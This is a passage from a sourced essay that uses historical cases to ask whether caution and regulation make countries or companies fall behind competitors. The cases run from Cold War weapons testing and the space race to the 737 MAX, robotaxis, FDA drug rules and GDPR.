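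Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet tests had brought "some substantial gains in weaponry" and that many of them were meant to improve missile defenses (transcript in Footage Farm's *Presidential Speech*). The critics were right that the Soviet Union would gain from the moratorium, although they had expected it to cheat by testing. But the advantage did not last long. The United States carried out 96 tests in 1962, and the Soviet Union carried out 79. The United States had roughly nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1961, and the Soviet Union never built a missile defense that could have stopped a large American attack. The third condition therefore fails, and the fourth probably does too.

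Much of the American delay came from dismantling the equipment and breaking up the teams, which the moratorium had not required. After a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests, the United States funded a program to stay ready to resume the banned tests.

### The halt since 1992

The United States again stopped testing nuclear weapons in September 1992, after more than 1,000 explosions. The Soviet Union had stopped in 1990, and China stopped in 1996, after 45 tests. American laboratories now check their aging weapons with computer simulations, lasers and experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

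In 2012 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the country could keep its nuclear arsenal safe and reliable without explosive tests, as long as it kept paying for the necessary scientists and facilities. The committee also judged that Russia or China might hide very small tests, but that to deploy a really new type of strategic weapon they would probably need several larger ones, which monitors would likely detect.

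The United States has much more test data than China, so a halt to nuclear testing that binds both countries probably delays China more and protects the American lead. But it doesn't limit how many weapons of existing designs a rival can build, and China roughly doubled its stockpile in the first half of the 2020s, to about 600 warheads.

In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of secretly conducting an explosive test in June 2020. China denied it, and outside monitors could not confirm it. If the accusation is true, the test was small, and the United States would have to weigh what China learned from it against what China could learn from an open return to testing.

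### Too many missiles and too few germs

Anyone who argues that a rival will gain from American restraint needs to know what the rival is doing, and during the Cold War both sides were often badly wrong about this. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, but it had only four in 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". American officials later also overestimated Soviet plans for chemical weapons. Two senior members of the Carter administration thought Moscow might use them first in a war, but a Soviet general told interviewers after the Cold War that they were only for retaliation. His account may be self-serving, but Zilinskas also thinks the weapons had a minor role in Soviet plans.

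With biological weapons, Western governments made the opposite error and underestimated the Soviet program. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 history describes American intelligence on the program in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". The Sverdlovsk outbreak raised suspicions. In 1980 an intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the facility there still had an active weapons program, though the State Department's representatives thought the evidence for current production was inadequate (State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*). But Western governments did not learn how large the program was until the 1989 defection.

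Part of the difference was that missiles are easier to count. Satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites, taken from 1960 on, disproved Khrushchev's boasts. A germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory from above, and the Soviet Union had good reason to keep its plants secret. Soviet officials made the opposite mistake and wrongly believed that the United States still had a secret germ weapons program. In 1972 a delegation led by the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet intelligence agencies told their scientists about the supposed American program but never found it.

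### Were biological weapons worth keeping?

People who fear falling behind can reply that Nixon gave up a weapon the United States hardly needed, and they are mostly right. The United States could renounce biological weapons because it kept thousands of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet officers opposed their own biological program for the same reason. But the successful trials count against this view, as does the Soviet Union's willingness to break a treaty and lie about it for two decades.

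The United States also kept up its biological research, and its companies and universities led the world in genetic engineering while Soviet biologists were using weapons money to try to catch up. Giving up the weapon did little to slow the country's progress in the underlying technology, but a limit on biological research in general might have slowed it.

Nuclear weapons were far more valuable, but in 1958 and 1992 the United States only stopped testing them and kept the weapons. Ukraine is a closer example of a country giving up a high-value weapon. It inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and by 1996 it had sent them all to Russia in return for money, reactor fuel and promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine didn't disarm mainly for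 safety or ethical reasons, so this wasn't restraint in the usual sense, but many Ukrainians now regret the decision. It is uncertain whether keeping the warheads would have protected them, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time, money and foreign tolerance to build a working arsenal.

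## How did competitors that cut safety fare?

In some races, an accident has stopped a careless competitor for years, although the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk did not stop the Soviet biological weapons program. If accidents usually cause such long delays, a careful competitor has less to fear from a careless one, because any lead the careless one gains may soon disappear.

### Early Soviet space flights

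The Soviet space program won nearly all the early firsts, and it took some serious risks to do it.

| | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite | October 1957 | January 1958 | 4 months |
| First person in orbit | April 1961 | February 1962 | 10 months |
| First crew of more than one | October 1964 | March 1965 | 5 months |
| First spacewalk | March 1965 | June 1965 | 11 weeks |

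NASA partly blames its own caution for losing the race to put a person in space in 1961. That January it launched a chimpanzee named Ham on a Redstone rocket, which produced too much thrust and carried the capsule past its landing area. Engineers added an uncrewed test flight in March, which went perfectly. NASA's *Mercury-Redstone Launch Vehicle* says the extra flight "came at a cost", because Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on April 12 and Alan Shepard did not fly until May 5. Shepard later said, "We had 'em by the short hairs, and we gave it away!" (AmericaSpace's *'We Had 'Em By the Short Hairs'* (2016)).

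The extra test may not be why Gagarin flew before Shepard. *Suborbital Flights into Space*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Mercury program, explains that Shepard's capsule needed 21 weeks of work at Cape Canaveral, including replacing corroded pipes, and could not have flown before May 2. The engineers might have worked faster if the rocket had been ready sooner, but they would have had to save three weeks to beat Gagarin. Some of the president's science advisers also had medical doubts about sending a person into space. According to the same chapter, NASA could not have gone ahead with Shepard so soon if Gagarin had not already flown, which means the Americans learned from a risk the Soviet Union had taken.

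The Soviet flights of 1964 and 1965 were much more reckless. To beat NASA's two-man Gemini capsule, engineers squeezed three cosmonauts into a modified version of Gagarin's one-man craft, with no pressure suits or ejection seats. Both crews survived, but during a spacewalk on the second flight, Alexei Leonov's suit swelled and stiffened so much that he had to let air out of it to get back in.

These risks brought the Soviet Union prestige. Siddiqi (2000), in the NASA history *Challenge to Apollo*, writes that Sputnik, the first satellite, changed the country's image from a land of obsolete farm machines to a technological superpower. Siddiqi also describes a successful technical gamble from 1952, when the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, skipped an intermediate missile and went straight to the R-7, the intercontinental missile that became the rocket for Sputnik and Gagarin. But the Soviet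 lead did not last, partly because these successes frightened the United States into a far larger effort to reach the Moon.

Even a terrible accident could delay a Soviet program only briefly. In October 1960, an R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad while workers were repairing it with its tanks full, killing about 100 people. Another R-16 flew successfully a little over three months later. The government hid the disaster until 1989.

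### The race to the Moon

The United States, which won the Moon race, was careless too. On January 27, 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in the first Apollo capsule meant to carry a crew. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the ground crew took five minutes to get through the three hatches. According to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, the test conditions were "extremely hazardous", but neither NASA nor its contractor had recognized the danger beforehand.

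After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA launched no crew for 21 months. It gave the capsule a quick-opening hatch, removed much of the flammable material and changed the cabin's air mixture at launch. Work on the rest of the program continued during the pause, including two uncrewed launches of the Saturn V Moon rocket, so the fire probably delayed the landing by much less than 21 months.

The Soviet program had its own disaster three months after the fire. It planned to launch two of its new Soyuz spacecraft a day apart and join them in orbit. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* reports that engineers had found at least 101 anomalies in the two craft by mid-April 1967. General Nikolai Kamanin, who coordinated the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he was not confident of success but did not have a strong enough reason to object. Vladimir Komarov took off on April 23. One of his solar panels failed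 to open, and sensors he needed to point the craft stopped working. Officials canceled the second launch, and two of its crew complained of "excessive caution and indecisiveness". Komarov died the next day when his parachutes failed. The second craft probably had the same parachute fault, so the cancellation probably saved its crew.

After the fatal Soyuz 1 crash in 1967, no cosmonaut flew for 18 months. NASA paused crewed flights for about as long after the Apollo 1 fire, so the two accidents did little to change which country was ahead.

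In late 1968 the Soviet Union missed a chance to send the first people around the Moon because it was careful. Two uncrewed Zond spacecraft had flown around the Moon, and both suffered serious faults on the way back. Air & Space's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* recounts how officials then canceled a flight that would have taken two cosmonauts around the Moon in early December, just ahead of Apollo 8. NASA took more risk by launching the Apollo 8 crew on the third Saturn V, although several engines had failed on the second, and sending them into orbit around the Moon.

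The clearest Soviet shortcut was in the N1, the rocket for the Moon landing. Its first stage had 30 engines that had to work together, but the program never fired the whole stage on the ground because that would have required an expensive new test stand. Zak, a historian of Russian spaceflight, notes that the program did test the engines for the upper stages that way. Leonid Voskresensky, one of Korolev's deputies, resigned in 1964 after arguing with him about the decision to skip the first-stage test. All four N1 launches, from February 1969 to November 1972, failed before the first stage had finished burning. The second rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed.

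NASA had taken a shortcut with its own rocket. Engineers usually flew a new rocket's first stage alone and added the others on later flights, but George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed programs, insisted on launching the Saturn V with every stage working from the first flight. Wernher von Braun, whose team designed the rocket, thought this "sounded reckless" but later said that it had made a landing in 1969 possible (Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!*). NASA could skip the partial flights because it had already fired each stage on the ground, so its spending on test stands made the program both safer and faster.

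### Money and feuds in the Soviet program

The N1 exploded because of the missing ground tests, but they were not why the Soviet Union lost the race. The rocket first flew only five months before Apollo 11 landed. Even if that launch had succeeded, the Soviet Union would have had very little time to test a lander and put a cosmonaut on the Moon.

According to Air & Space, the Soviet leadership approved a Moon landing only in August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy set the American goal. Korolev had to compete with other designers, who won approval for rival projects even after losing to him. Two successive defense ministers opposed the lunar program, and the military, which controlled much of the money, preferred to spend it on missiles. NASA, by contrast, had a single plan and received more than 4 percent of the federal budget at its peak.

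Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, describes the worst of the feuds, which was between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading rocket engine designer. Glushko wanted the N1 to burn propellants that ignite on contact with each other, while Korolev preferred liquid oxygen and kerosene. In 1962 a commission chose Korolev's propellants because they were more efficient, cheaper and safer, since Glushko's were highly toxic. Glushko refused to build the engines, so the job went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose organization had never flown a rocket engine. His engines had less than a quarter of the thrust of the Saturn V's, so the N1 needed 30 of them. The choice of propellants, made partly for safety, therefore helped create the problem that the missing tests would have revealed.

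Lack of money caused the shortcut and also slowed the program in other ways, so the shortcut was not solely to blame. *Challenge to Apollo* also warns against treating the N1's failure as inevitable. With a test stand and a few more years of support, the rocket might well have flown successfully, though not in time to win the race to the Moon.

### Nuclear submarines

The American and Soviet navies make a better comparison, because both had plenty of money. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor program for more than thirty years. He interviewed officers himself before they could serve on nuclear ships and held contractors to strict standards.

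Before the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea, Rickover's team built a copy of its reactor in the Idaho desert. In June 1953 they ran it at full power for more than 100 hours, long enough to cross the Atlantic (*Naval Nuclear Power*). The test was expensive but probably didn't delay the submarine much, because shipbuilders were already at work on it. The *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, and the first Soviet nuclear submarine, K-3, followed in July 1958. The United States kept its lead under Rickover's standards, and the Soviet Union didn't build its first boat any faster, since each took a little under three years from the laying of its keel.

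K-3 was faster than the *Nautilus*, with a top speed of about 30 knots compared with 23. But its class had "a disturbing tendency to catastrophic accidents", according to The National Interest's *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer* (2017). K-8, of the same class, had an accident in 1960, according to a list compiled for NKS, a Nordic nuclear safety research group. In July 1961, a reactor on K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles, lost its coolant. It had no backup cooling system, so crewmen went into the reactor compartment to improvise one, and eight of them died of radiation poisoning within weeks. In August 1985, workers refueling K-431 near Vladivostok lifted the reactor's lid too far (The National Interest's *Chernobyl At Sea*). The reactor exploded and killed ten people.

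Admiral Bruce DeMars, Rickover's second successor, told Congress in 1990 that the Soviets had had "real reactor accidents" (The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Subs*). The US Navy has reported nothing comparable, but it lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, with 228 people on board. Investigators thought a leak on the *Thresher* had probably caused its reactor to shut down. Restarting a reactor under Rickover's safety rules took several minutes, which the crew didn't have, so the precaution made the accident harder to survive. The Navy later shortened the procedure.

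The accidents didn't stop the Soviet program. By the mid-1990s Soviet and Russian shipyards had built about 245 nuclear submarines, compared with fewer than 200 American ones. The Soviet Union also took bigger technical risks. In the 1970s its Alfa class exceeded 40 knots with a reactor cooled by liquid metal, which could freeze if the crew let it get too cold. Rickover had tried a different liquid metal in the 1950s and abandoned it after leaks. His caution probably made American submarines slower, but they were also much quieter for most of the Cold War, and quietness is usually more useful to a submarine than speed.

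### The Comet and the 737 MAX

Britain began the first passenger jet service in May 1952 with the de Havilland Comet. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes, but flights resumed in March before anyone had found the cause. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

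Investigators put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. The metal skin tore open after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland had tested part of a cabin through many more cycles than that, but it had first subjected the same part to a very high pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal. The original design therefore reflected how little engineers knew about metal fatigue, and it was less of a gamble than resuming flights before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

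A redesigned Comet began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the Boeing 707 did. By then Britain had lost its lead of more than six years. Boeing eventually built about 1,000 of the 707, while de Havilland built 114 Comets of all types. The crashes were one reason the Comet fell behind, but the 707 could also carry about twice as many passengers, and Air Force orders for a related tanker had helped Boeing pay for its factory. Boeing also had time to learn from the British investigation.

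Boeing was the careless competitor sixty years later. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a more efficient version of its best-selling airliner. Boeing responded the next year by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing also left the software out of the pilots' manual. It wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

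At first this worked. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017, about 16 months after the A320neo, and won around 5,000 orders. Then two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after bad sensor readings triggered the software. The crashes killed 346 people. American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing estimated in January 2020 that this would cost it more than $18 billion. Boeing's airliner deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863.

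Boeing is still behind Airbus, which had delivered 710 airliners by the end of November 2026 and was aiming for 870 for the year (Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026)). Boeing will miss its goal of 500 MAX deliveries and is preparing to cut about 5 percent of the workforce in its airliner business, according to KIRO 7's *Boeing's 737 MAX deliveries fall to lowest monthly total since November 2025* (2026). It has struggled to build a steady 47 MAXs a month, which its chief executive attributes to slow wing production (Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). It hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*).

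The crashes caused only part of this gap. The A320neo already had more orders than the MAX before the crashes, and Boeing has since faced a pandemic, a strike and manufacturing faults in other models. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts, and regulators limited production. But Boeing has survived, partly because airlines that want to switch to Airbus have to wait years for a plane.

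### Automated driving

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber had also reduced the number of people supervising each car from two to one, and the supervisor in this car was looking at a phone. Uber stopped its tests for nine months. In December 2020 it announced a deal to give its self-driving business to another company, Aurora.

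Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, lasted longer. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had withheld the video of the dragging. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi service in December 2024.

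Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 and has since expanded a few cities at a time. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*) and added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company leads in rides but may not yet lead in profit, because its cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

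Waymo's caution probably helped, but so did its early start. It began as a Google project in 2009, several years before Cruise or Uber's program existed, and its owner had the money to wait. Waymo has also made mistakes, and in December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Because all three companies are American, the comparison can't show whether stricter rules would help or hurt a country.

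### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb program of the Second World War is the strongest example of a program that benefited from accepting danger. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi planned to build the first nuclear reactor in a forest outside Chicago, but a labor dispute delayed construction. The program's leaders let him build it under the stands of a university stadium in the city instead, without telling the university's president. The reactor had no radiation shield and no cooling system. It started on December 2 and worked as Fermi had predicted.

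In July 1945, fallout from the first atomic bomb test landed on ranches in New Mexico, and officials neither warned nor evacuated the people who lived there. Three weeks later, the United States dropped a bomb of a different, untested design on Hiroshima. The program had its weapon before the war ended, and a delay of several months might have prevented that.

Most of the Manhattan Project's speed came from its resources and from parallel work rather than from cutting safety. It spent about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people and pursued several methods of making bomb material at once in case some failed. Germany, the rival American leaders feared, was also far behind, since it had decided against a full-scale bomb program in 1942. The United States could have been more careful and still have beaten Germany, but its leaders didn't know how far behind Germany was.

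The Soviet Union accepted even more danger to catch up. Its plutonium plant in the Urals exposed workers to very high doses of radiation and dumped radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date. Spying and a huge workforce also helped the Soviet Union move quickly, but better protection would almost certainly have slowed the plant down.

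### Why famous disasters mislead

People remember the shortcuts that ended in disaster and forget most of the others. Suppose 100 companies skip a safety test, 10 of them have a catastrophe, and 60 of the rest reach the market a year early with no harm done. A history of famous accidents would include the 10 and make skipping the test look ruinous, even though six times as many companies benefited from it. Before listing lost submarines in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, Cox (2018) similarly warns readers to compare the list with several thousand safe patrols.

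Hindsight also affects which choices people call reckless. If the N1 had succeeded, its designers' decision to skip the ground tests might now look as clever as Mueller's decision to launch the whole Saturn V at once. Historians would probably treat Apollo 8 as the worst case of American haste if it had stranded its crew at the Moon. Lists of famous breakthroughs create the opposite bias, because they leave out the gambles that failed.

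An accident also sets a program back more when outsiders can halt the work. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX and took Cruise's driverless cars off the road, and public fear helped keep most of Japan's reactors shut after Fukushima. The Soviet missile and submarine programs could hide their accidents and carry on. The Pentagon kept buying F-35s while it repaired the ones built before testing ended. A careless company that sells to the public is therefore more likely than a secret military program to lose its lead after an accident.

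A fairer test would be to rate the precautions of every airliner or reactor program in a given period before its outcome was known, then compare the results. Races between great powers involve too few programs for this, but regulated industries have many more.

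## What do statistical studies of regulated industries find?

A researcher who studies drugs or phone apps can count thousands of products, including unremarkable ones. Counting also helps with products that nobody made, which leave little trace in history. The physicist Edward Teller once proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb, and both the United States and the Soviet Union worked on nuclear-powered bombers, but none of these weapons entered service. Governments have started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. People remember the weapons that countries raced to build and forget the others, so they may overestimate how often a rival goes ahead when a country holds back. But many of these projects ended because of cost or because something better came along, so they aren't all examples of restraint.

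Losses caused by regulation can go unrecorded in the same way. Nobody can name the drugs that companies never developed because the trials would have cost too much, but a fall in the number of new drugs may show that some are missing.

### Drug approval after 1962

From 1938, an American company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within a set time. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but the scandal persuaded Congress to pass a stricter one, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now also had to prove that a drug worked, submit their plans before testing it on people, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it, however long that took. The average wait rose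 from seven months to 27 months by 1967.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the pre-1962 relationship between new drugs, prescription sales and spending on doctors to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 a year in the later period without the 1962 law. He attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law. The law saved people from wasting money on drugs that didn't work, but Peltzman thought they lost much more from missing good ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

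The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model predicted a recovery that did not happen, and that missing recovery makes up more than half of the estimated loss. Measured from 27, the fall is only about 11 drugs a year. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, also object that the model leaves out other possible causes. For example, researchers may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, and thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law.

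Britain is a useful comparison because those other causes should have affected it too. It began to review the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many went on sale first in Britain as in the United States. Wardell called this the "drug lag". For example, British doctors could prescribe the heart drug propranolol from 1965, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973.

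The drug lag measures how long patients waited, which may have little to do with how inventive a country's companies are. For each country, Grabowski and colleagues therefore divided the number of new drugs both discovered and sold there by the industry's research spending. The figures below are new drugs per $10 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
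| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1962–66 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

By the late 1960s, the number of new drugs produced per dollar had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall came entirely from causes that both countries shared, American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More detailed versions of the calculation found that the law raised the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise over the decade.

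The British figures cover only two years before the American law, too few to check whether the two countries had been following parallel trends. One bias probably lowers the estimate, because British companies also sold drugs in the United States and so the law raised their costs too. The last row of the table further supports the idea that the rules mattered. In 1971 Britain began to require proof that drugs worked, and its output per dollar then fell by more than half, while the American figure fell by about a quarter.

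Some of the missing drugs would have mattered little. Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues report in *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology* that after 1971 several weaker British companies left the business and fewer minor drugs for the local market appeared. The strongest British companies turned to more ambitious drugs that they could sell worldwide.

### How the United States came to lead under strict rules

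*Determinants of National Pharmaceutical Competitive Advantage*, a chapter of a National Academies report, found that American companies' share of sales by the world's major drug companies fell from 61 percent in 1959 to 35 percent in 1978. But the American share also fell from 66 to 32 percent in chemicals and from 76 to 47 percent in electronics and appliances, as Europe and Japan recovered from the war. The chapter still suggested that drug regulation had done damage, because the American share of drug research had fallen much more than its share of research in other industries.

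European companies were also strong before the American law could have helped them. They produced 65 percent of the world's new medicines between 1960 and 1965, according to *Lessons From Europe’s Loss of Biopharma Leadership, and Its Attempts to Recover* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that opposes drug price controls. In 1990 European companies still accounted for 49 percent of global drug research spending, compared with 33 percent for American ones. ITIF (2025) puts the European share at 29 percent today and the American share at 55 percent.

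The United States took the lead in getting new drugs first while still requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. The wait for approval shortened under a 1992 law. Drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to meet deadlines. Grabowski and Wang (2006) found in *The Quantity And Quality Of Worldwide New Drug Introductions, 1982–2003* that, among drugs that were the first of their kind, the United States was the first country to get 26 percent in 1982–1992 and 68 percent in 1993–2003.

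The change in who developed these drugs was much smaller. American companies developed 24 in the first period and 30 in the second, while European companies developed 23 and then 27. The narrow American lead is uncertain because Grabowski and Wang could count a drug as the first of its kind only if it was on sale in the United States.

Researchers also disagree about when the drug lag ended. *Do International Launch Strategies of Pharmaceutical Corporations Respond to Changes* (Varol, Costa-Font and McGuire, 2010) followed 845 drugs sold in both the United States and Britain. Among seven large markets, the United States was the second slowest to get drugs launched between 1960 and 1984, one of the fastest over the next decade, and the fastest after 1995. Varol and colleagues attribute the improvement to a 1984 law that restored some of the patent life companies lost during testing and approval.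 But their middle period also includes the 1992 law aimed at faster reviews. *The drug lag* (1989) found that Britain still got 114 new drugs first between 1977 and 1987, compared with 41 for the United States, and Grabowski and Wang found the United States well behind until 1992. Faster reviews therefore probably did more than longer patents to end the lag. More recently, Pink Sheet's *Pharma Looks To America First* found that the FDA had acted before European regulators on 80 percent of the products that both approved.

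Cockburn and colleagues go further and list strict approval among the policies that made the American industry strong. It favored companies with good scientists over those that mostly sold slight variations on existing drugs. It also protected them from cheap copies, because until 1984 generic drug makers had to repeat expensive human trials. Generics had only 2 percent of the American market in 1980. That helped the companies' profits and research budgets, but patients paid higher prices.

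Other countries' experience gives this argument only partial support. France, Italy and Japan were less demanding than the United States, and few of their companies succeeded abroad. But Italy and Japan didn't allow patents on drugs themselves until the late 1970s, which gave companies little reason to invent any. Germany was also less demanding, yet it had some of the world's strongest drug companies. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a review of earlier studies, reports that Sweden had one of the longest delays. Even so, the Swedish company Astra developed the ulcer drug omeprazole, which became the world's best-selling medicine in the 1990s.

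Drug prices and public research funding probably mattered more than the approval standard. American companies could set their own prices in the world's largest drug market, while most European governments held prices down. The United States also spent far more public money on medical research. The 1962 law meets the first of the four conditions, and the comparison with Britain suggests that it met the second for a time. It does not meet the third, because the United States went on to lead the industry.

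Slow approval could still hurt patients even if it did not hurt their country's companies. *Peltzman Revisited*, for example, estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

### China's faster drug trials

Before 2018, a company in China often waited more than a year for permission to start testing a drug on people. Since then, companies have been able to start if regulators don't object within 60 working days, and in 2025 regulators cut this to 30 for some innovative drugs. The United States has had a 30-day wait since 1970, so China's rules have only caught up. But Chinese hospitals can often run small early trials more quickly and cheaply, and they have many patients to enroll.

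Companies based in mainland China or Hong Kong produced 28 of the world's 81 new drugs in 2024, and American companies produced 25, according to figures from the European drug industry reported by Born2Invest. American companies had produced 39 in 2020. Large Western companies now regularly buy the rights to Chinese drugs, so at least some of those drugs must be valuable.

Counts of new drugs have misled people about a rival before. Japanese companies introduced 125 new drugs from 1982 to 1992, slightly more than American companies did, and some Americans worried that Japan was taking over the industry. But Grabowski and Wang found that only 12 of the Japanese drugs reached most of the seven largest markets, compared with 66 of the American ones. Many of China's new drugs have also so far been sold only in China, and it will take several years to see how many succeed elsewhere.

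China also tightened some of its rules. In 2015 regulators ordered companies to check their trial data for fraud and errors, and companies withdrew most of the applications involved. In 2017 China joined the international body that sets common standards for drug trials. Its drug industry grew as regulation became both faster and stricter, with a lot of help from government money and from scientists returning from abroad.

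### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and regulators can fine them up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue.

The economists Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals for technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. In the first four months under the law, the weekly number of deals in the EU fell by about 18 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal raised about 40 percent less. The effects were largest for companies less than three years old.

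Four months is a short time, and some investors may have waited to see how regulators would enforce the law. American venture capital was also booming in 2018, which would make Europe look worse by comparison. If some investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, the figures also overstate the absolute loss in Europe.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. But developers can't tell in advance which apps will become popular, so Janssen and colleagues argue that fewer new apps also means fewer future successes. They estimate that in the long run people will use apps about a third less than they would have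 without the law.

This study mainly compares the store before and after the law, because the law applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was. Google was also removing apps that broke its own rules during these years, which may account for some of the losses.

The law covered foreign developers too, so the loss of apps is weak evidence of whether Europe fell behind. But the law may have helped at least one American company. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites with European visitors cut the number of outside technology companies they shared data with by about 15 percent in the law's first week. Google lost less business than its smaller competitors, so its relative share grew. The effect on the number of partners faded by the end of 2018. Europe had few leading internet companies before the law existed, so the law can't be the original reason for the shortage.

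### French firms with 49 employees

Companies within France can be compared with one another because labor law imposes many extra duties on those that reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. Suppose a company with 48 employees thinks of a better product but would need to hire five people to make it. The new duties could cost more than the product earns, so the company has less reason to develop it.

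Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen tested this with patent and employment records for French firms. The share of firms that innovate rises with size but drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their products grew, firms just below that threshold responded with fewer new inventions than other firms did. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules work like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce innovation across France by 5 to 6 percent.

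The loss was almost entirely in minor improvements. A firm with a major invention expects to grow well past 50 employees, so the threshold matters little to it. A country could therefore lose quite a few patents and still make the discoveries that decide who leads a field.

The drop just below 50 employees appears in the records, but the national figure depends on a mathematical model of how firms grow. The study compares French firms only with each other, so it doesn't show whether German or American competitors gained anything. These labor rules apply only once a firm reaches a fixed size, so they may affect firms differently from a safety rule that covers every firm.

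### Can strict rules make companies more competitive?

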